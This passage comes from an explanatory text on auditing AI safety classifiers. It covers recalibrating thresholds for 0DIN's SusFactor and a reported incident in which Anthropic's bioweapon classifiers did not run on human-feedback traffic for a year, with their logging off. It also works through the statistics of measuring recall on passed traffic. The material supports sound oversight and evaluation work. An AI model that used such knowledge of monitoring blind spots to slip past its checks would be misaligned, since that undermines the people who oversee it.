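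Thresholds need rechecking even when the model stays the same. 0DIN recommends doing this with a fresh labelled sample about once a quarter and after every SusFactor update, since users, attackers and scores all change. Customers should also tune the threshold on the version they will run, because the same threshold can give different verdicts on the same long prompt. 0DIN's sample code for a self-hosted copy cuts off prompts after 512 tokens, while the hosted service splits long prompts into pieces and scores each one.

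An auditor needs to know which model, prompt template and thresholds produced each verdict, and whether the classifier ran at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging. The classifiers' recall on this traffic was zero, however high it may have been on a test set, and the missing logs made the gap harder to notice.

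Checking recall in live traffic requires labelling items that the classifier passed. In the earlier example of 10,000 items with 1% unsafe, 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the classifier passes 9,415 items, of which only 10 are unsafe. A reviewer who checks 1,000 of these at random will find about one unsafe item. A precise estimate of recall from random checks takes tens of thousands of labels. A stronger classifier can check items more cheaply than a reviewer, as at Anthropic, but its own mistakes then affect the estimate.

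Operators' reports also rarely allow comparisons with other products. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other makers of child-safety classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their tools have the same gaps between groups. According to ROOST, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks in its card. Such benchmarks could allow comparisons of products at the same false positive rate. None of the four accounts compares a retrained classifier with the old one at a new threshold on the same traffic.
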